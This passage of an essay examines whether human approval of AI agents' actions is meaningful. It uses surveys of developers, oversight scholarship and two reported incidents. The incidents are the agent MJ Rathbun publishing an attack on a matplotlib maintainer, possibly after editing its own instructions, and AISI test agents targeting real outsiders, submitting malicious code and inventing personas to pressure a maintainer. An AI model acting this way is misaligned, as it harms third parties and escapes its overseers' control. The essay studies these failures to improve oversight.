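Developers who know about the risks of AI agents may not supervise them more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents, which write software and can also run commands and read files. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjusting for how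 often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that oversight duties can do harm. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, such as telling an algorithm's good recommendations from bad ones. But the policies let an agency say that a human has the final word, which makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and shifts responsibility from the agency and the vendor to the official overseeing the algorithm. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt it.

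His argument depends on how well people supervise, which varies. Nobody has shown that a clerk with hundreds of credit applications to process can supervise as well as the trained operator of a ship's automatic gun. Green's demand for evidence would allow for that difference, but a company might satisfy the second item of Article 14 with an on-screen warning and half an hour's training.

The human in the loop can also end up shielding the system from blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019) takes its title from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light went out when the system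 sent a signal to close a valve, but the valve had stuck open. The operators thought it had closed and made the accident worse, and they received much of the blame.

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, only partly fits this description. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but she could have braked if she had been watching the road.

A rule against blaming the machine, such as California's Assembly Bill 316, still lets a company blame the employee who clicked "approve". Article 26 partly helps the employee, because it requires the firm to support the people who oversee the system. A firm that expects one clerk to approve 400 orders a day would struggle to show that it had done so.

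### How people supervise agents in practice

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) reprints the text of a 2026 Anthropic study that used records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. According to The Decoder, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic found that the share rose to over 40% among people who had used the tool about 750 times.

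Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is the work that follows a user's message.) With experience, many people therefore seem to move from approving actions to monitoring them, and so from deciding on an act to at most letting it happen.

Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, short enough to watch easily. But the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes the previous October. Probably few people watch a program closely for that long.

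The records can't show whether users were paying attention. Experienced users may interrupt more because they are more alert, or because they attempt harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often. Users who approve everything automatically can only step in by interrupting, so some of the rise in interruptions may follow from the change of setting. Experienced users may also have been more trusting from the start, since people who disliked the tool presumably gave up long before their 750th session. Anthropic noted that some of the shift may reflect users adjusting a cautious default to suit their preferences.

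*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of the permission requests they receive. This could mean that most of the requests are sensible, or that people have stopped reading them.

Surveys give some evidence of how carefully people read permission requests, though respondents probably exaggerate their own diligence. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half of these said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

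People also supervise some parts of an agent's work more closely than others. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about half the developers carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Yet 61% of these developers often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is a gap in supervision because an action can do damage that never shows up in the code. For example, an agent might read a file of passwords while fixing a bug and still produce a good fix.

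Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems did so more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did, so most might struggle to find out afterwards what they had approved.

All of this evidence comes from people who write software, many of whom could recognise a dangerous command if they read it. The manager, who knows about parts but not programming, would probably do worse with the same requests.

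### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, a coding agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library. According to Willison (2026), the agent had proposed a small performance improvement, and after Shambaugh closed the proposal, it replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

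The operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had set the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it, and had told it to manage nearly everything else itself. Day to day, the operator sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published.

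The agent also had a configuration file describing its character. The file described it as a programming god and included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech and not back down when it was right. It had rules against being obnoxious and leaking private information, and allowed everything else. Nothing enforced these rules except the model's tendency to follow them. Shambaugh was struck most by how ordinary the file was, with none of the tricks people normally use to make a model misbehave.

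The operator may not have written the whole file. It invited the agent to revise it, and the operator said they didn't know when the lines about free speech and not backing down had appeared. If the agent added those lines, the operator only let the software change its own instructions and didn't specify the traits that probably led to the attack. The manager's ceiling of $10,000 would likewise do very little to limit the purchasing agent if the agent could edit it.

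The operator said they didn't know why the agent wrote the attack, and they presumably hadn't foreseen a long post about one volunteer. But an agent with a combative character, a blog and instructions to answer its critics was quite likely to abuse somebody in public eventually. In that respect the operator resembles Jeff, the rude manager. The comparison is close if the operator wrote the combative lines, but weaker if the agent added them, because the operator then had less reason, though still some, to expect trouble.

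The operator could easily have stopped the attack by asking to see each post before publication, or by messaging the agent at any point during the 59 hours in which it proposed the code, attacked Shambaugh and later apologised. After hearing of the criticism, the operator only told the agent to be more professional, and it was still running six days after the attack appeared. The operator may not have been the author of the post, but decided to keep the agent running after hearing about it.

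All this assumes that the operator's account is true. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He had records of the agent's public activity but not of what the operator told it. If the operator ordered or approved the attack, it would be the operator's own act, just as a forged complaint is the manager's if the manager asks for it.

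### A security test that reached outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models could carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it asked agents to obtain a protected piece of data from a simulated network, in 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, in ten of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and an OpenAI model took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs.

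In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm from any of the 19 actions.

AISI had specified the goal, deliberately switched on internet access and disabled the developers' filters against misuse. It hadn't told the agents to deceive anyone, but it also hadn't forbidden them to approach outsiders, because that had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without leaving the intended task. But the agent went beyond the test in other runs where it had what it needed, so the mistake doesn't fully explain its behaviour.

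The agents had internet access for downloading tools, and the institute said it hadn't anticipated that they would use it to target real people. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered soon enough as models improved. Its staff couldn't have been expected to foresee the invented supporters. But an agent told to attack a network, with no filters against attacking and an open internet connection, might well attack something outside the test. That risk was foreseeable in enough detail to trace responsibility to the institute.

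AISI was also able to stop the agents but did not know that it needed to. The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody was monitoring the tests in a way that would have caught it. On 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff shut down every run within an hour. A stop button like the one in Article 14 would have made little difference during the first three days.

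In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute (2026) later examined why the model acted as it did. In simulated repeats, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models. A supervisor reading the model's reasoning during the test might therefore have concluded that no outsider was involved. In its own October follow-up, AISI (2026) stressed that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

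This unusual test used permissions that ordinary users don't get, so it isn't evidence of how often deployed agents do such things. It does show that an organisation full of experts can configure an agent without realising what it has allowed the agent to do.

### What an approval must contain

In both incidents, someone who wasn't supervising the agent provided the most effective check. Shambaugh closed one proposal, and another maintainer refused the malicious code despite pressure from fake personas. Projects of this kind normally accept outside code only after one of their own members has reviewed it, and this process is a good model for an approval that makes an act the approver's own.

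| Condition | A maintainer reviewing code | The manager approving 180 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A specific proposal | The exact lines to add or remove | The quantity, price, supplier and total |
| Understanding | Knows the project and can test the change | Can see the stock count and the notice about delays, not just the agent's summary |
| Time | Usually has no deadline | Has long enough to read both |
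| A real alternative | Can refuse or ask for changes | Can refuse, change the quantity or wait |
| A record | The discussion stays online | The software saves what the manager saw and chose |

The first condition follows from the difference between a script and a configured agent, since approving "restocking" does not settle the figure of 180. The approval must also apply only to what the screen showed. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had approved an action, but the agent did something different from what they expected. Software can prevent this by cancelling the approval if the quantity or price changes, much as the House of Representatives required a new exact instruction for every proxy vote. A specific proposal also removes the cover that vague goals gave people in the die-roll experiments, because the approver can see the lie before sending it.

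It is harder to ensure that approvers understand what they are approving. If the maintainer had believed the invented supporters and accepted the malicious code, accepting it would have been the maintainer's act, but sabotaging the project would not, for the same reason that the unwitting nurse isn't the poisoner. A manager who approves 180 units because of a shortage the agent made up is in a similar position. Approvers therefore need some evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Wu and colleagues found that developers who compared the old and new code line by line were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. The survey can't establish cause, but the comparison does give people something concrete to check.

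The time needed to review an order depends on what there is to check. Half a minute may be enough for one order of a familiar part. A clerk who handles 400 orders in an eight-hour day has at most 72 seconds for each, even without breaks, and probably couldn't read the supplier's notice in that time.

A person's refusal has to affect what the agent does next. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that let the user accept or reject an action, edit it before approving it, or attach comments. Salerno and colleagues recommend separating the rejection of a single action from the rejection of a whole approach. Otherwise the agent could respond to a refusal of 180 units by proposing 179. An employer can also leave clerks with no real option to refuse, without changing the software, for example by penalising those who slow things down.

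Unlike the other conditions, the record doesn't make the act anyone's. A manager who carefully considered and approved the order made it their own, even if the computer then lost the file. But without a record, nobody can tell that manager from one who clicked after four seconds, which was the problem with the documents signed by President Biden's autopen. The logs that Article 26 requires will help only if they record what the supervisor saw as well as the button press.

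When one of the other four conditions fails, clicking to approve is still an act, and it may be a careless one. A clerk who approves an order without reading it can fairly be held responsible for letting it through. But if the employer left no time to read it, the employer is more at fault, and blaming the clerk for the order itself makes the clerk one of Elish's crumple zones.

### Speed, and limits set in advance

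One objection is that nobody would use an agent that had to meet these conditions at every step. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. At that rate, an eight-hour day would bring 2,880 requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Asking about everything would very likely lead to worse approvals as well as slower work, because people stop reading requests when most of them are trivial.

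Developers can reduce how often an agent asks for approval. Some tools let the user approve or reject a whole plan at once. Others let the agent work freely inside a closed-off part of the computer and ask only when it needs to reach outside. The manager could likewise approve a plan to buy up to 180 units from a named supplier this morning at no more than $56 each, and the agent could then decide the timing without asking again.

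When people can undo an act, such limits may be enough without approval of each individual act. If the firm can cancel orders free of charge until the evening, the manager can review the day's orders at five o'clock and cancel the ones that make no sense. If the manager then lets the order for 180 units stand, that is a decision about that order, made with the figures in view and a real alternative. It comes after the act, but it can meet the same conditions as a decision made beforehand, provided that somebody actually reviews the orders.

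*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that people will set useful limits. In its experiment, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. A second was asked only about actions that a model had flagged. The third began by setting rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

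| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user, every time | 60% | 18.0 |
| A model, which passed some actions to the user | 54% | 10.0 |
| The user's own rules | 40% | 10.9 |

The people who set rules blocked the least, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually approved the action when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 of the actions they covered.

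The result is weaker evidence against setting limits in advance than it appears. A rule that the assistant must ask isn't a limit, since it leaves the decision for later. Yan also counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't call for it, whether or not the participant liked the idea. The request stated the price of the lounge pass, so someone who said yes may have wanted one, and buying it would then have been their own decision even though the assistant suggested it. The money was imaginary, and some participants joined the rules group after random assignment ended. Still, anyone who relies on limits needs to make them definite, which most participants didn't do.

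The software also has to recognise which acts a limit covers. In a separate test, Yan used a language model to sort tools by what they could do, then simulated a ban on each category of action. The bans failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a banned category. A spending ceiling is easier to enforce because a program only has to compare two numbers. However, the ceiling must apply to total spending, or the agent could repeat the script's mistake and fill the storeroom through a series of individually reasonable orders.

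Whether people can undo an act depends partly on whom it affects. The operator of MJ Rathbun could have deleted the post about Shambaugh in a minute, but could not have made its readers forget it. Payments, messages to strangers, and disclosures of private information are also hard to undo fully. Such acts seem to be a small part of what agents do. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy classed only 0.8% of the actions it examined from other developers' agents as irreversible. Even if the true share is several times higher, requiring proper approval for each one would not slow most of the work.

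Many users would probably accept that much delay. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted their agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The objection about speed is also weak in the two incidents. AISI could have let its agents download tools from an approved list of sites without human approval, and has since begun to build finer controls of this kind. MJ Rathbun could have kept fixing bugs at full speed while its operator read its blog posts before they were published.
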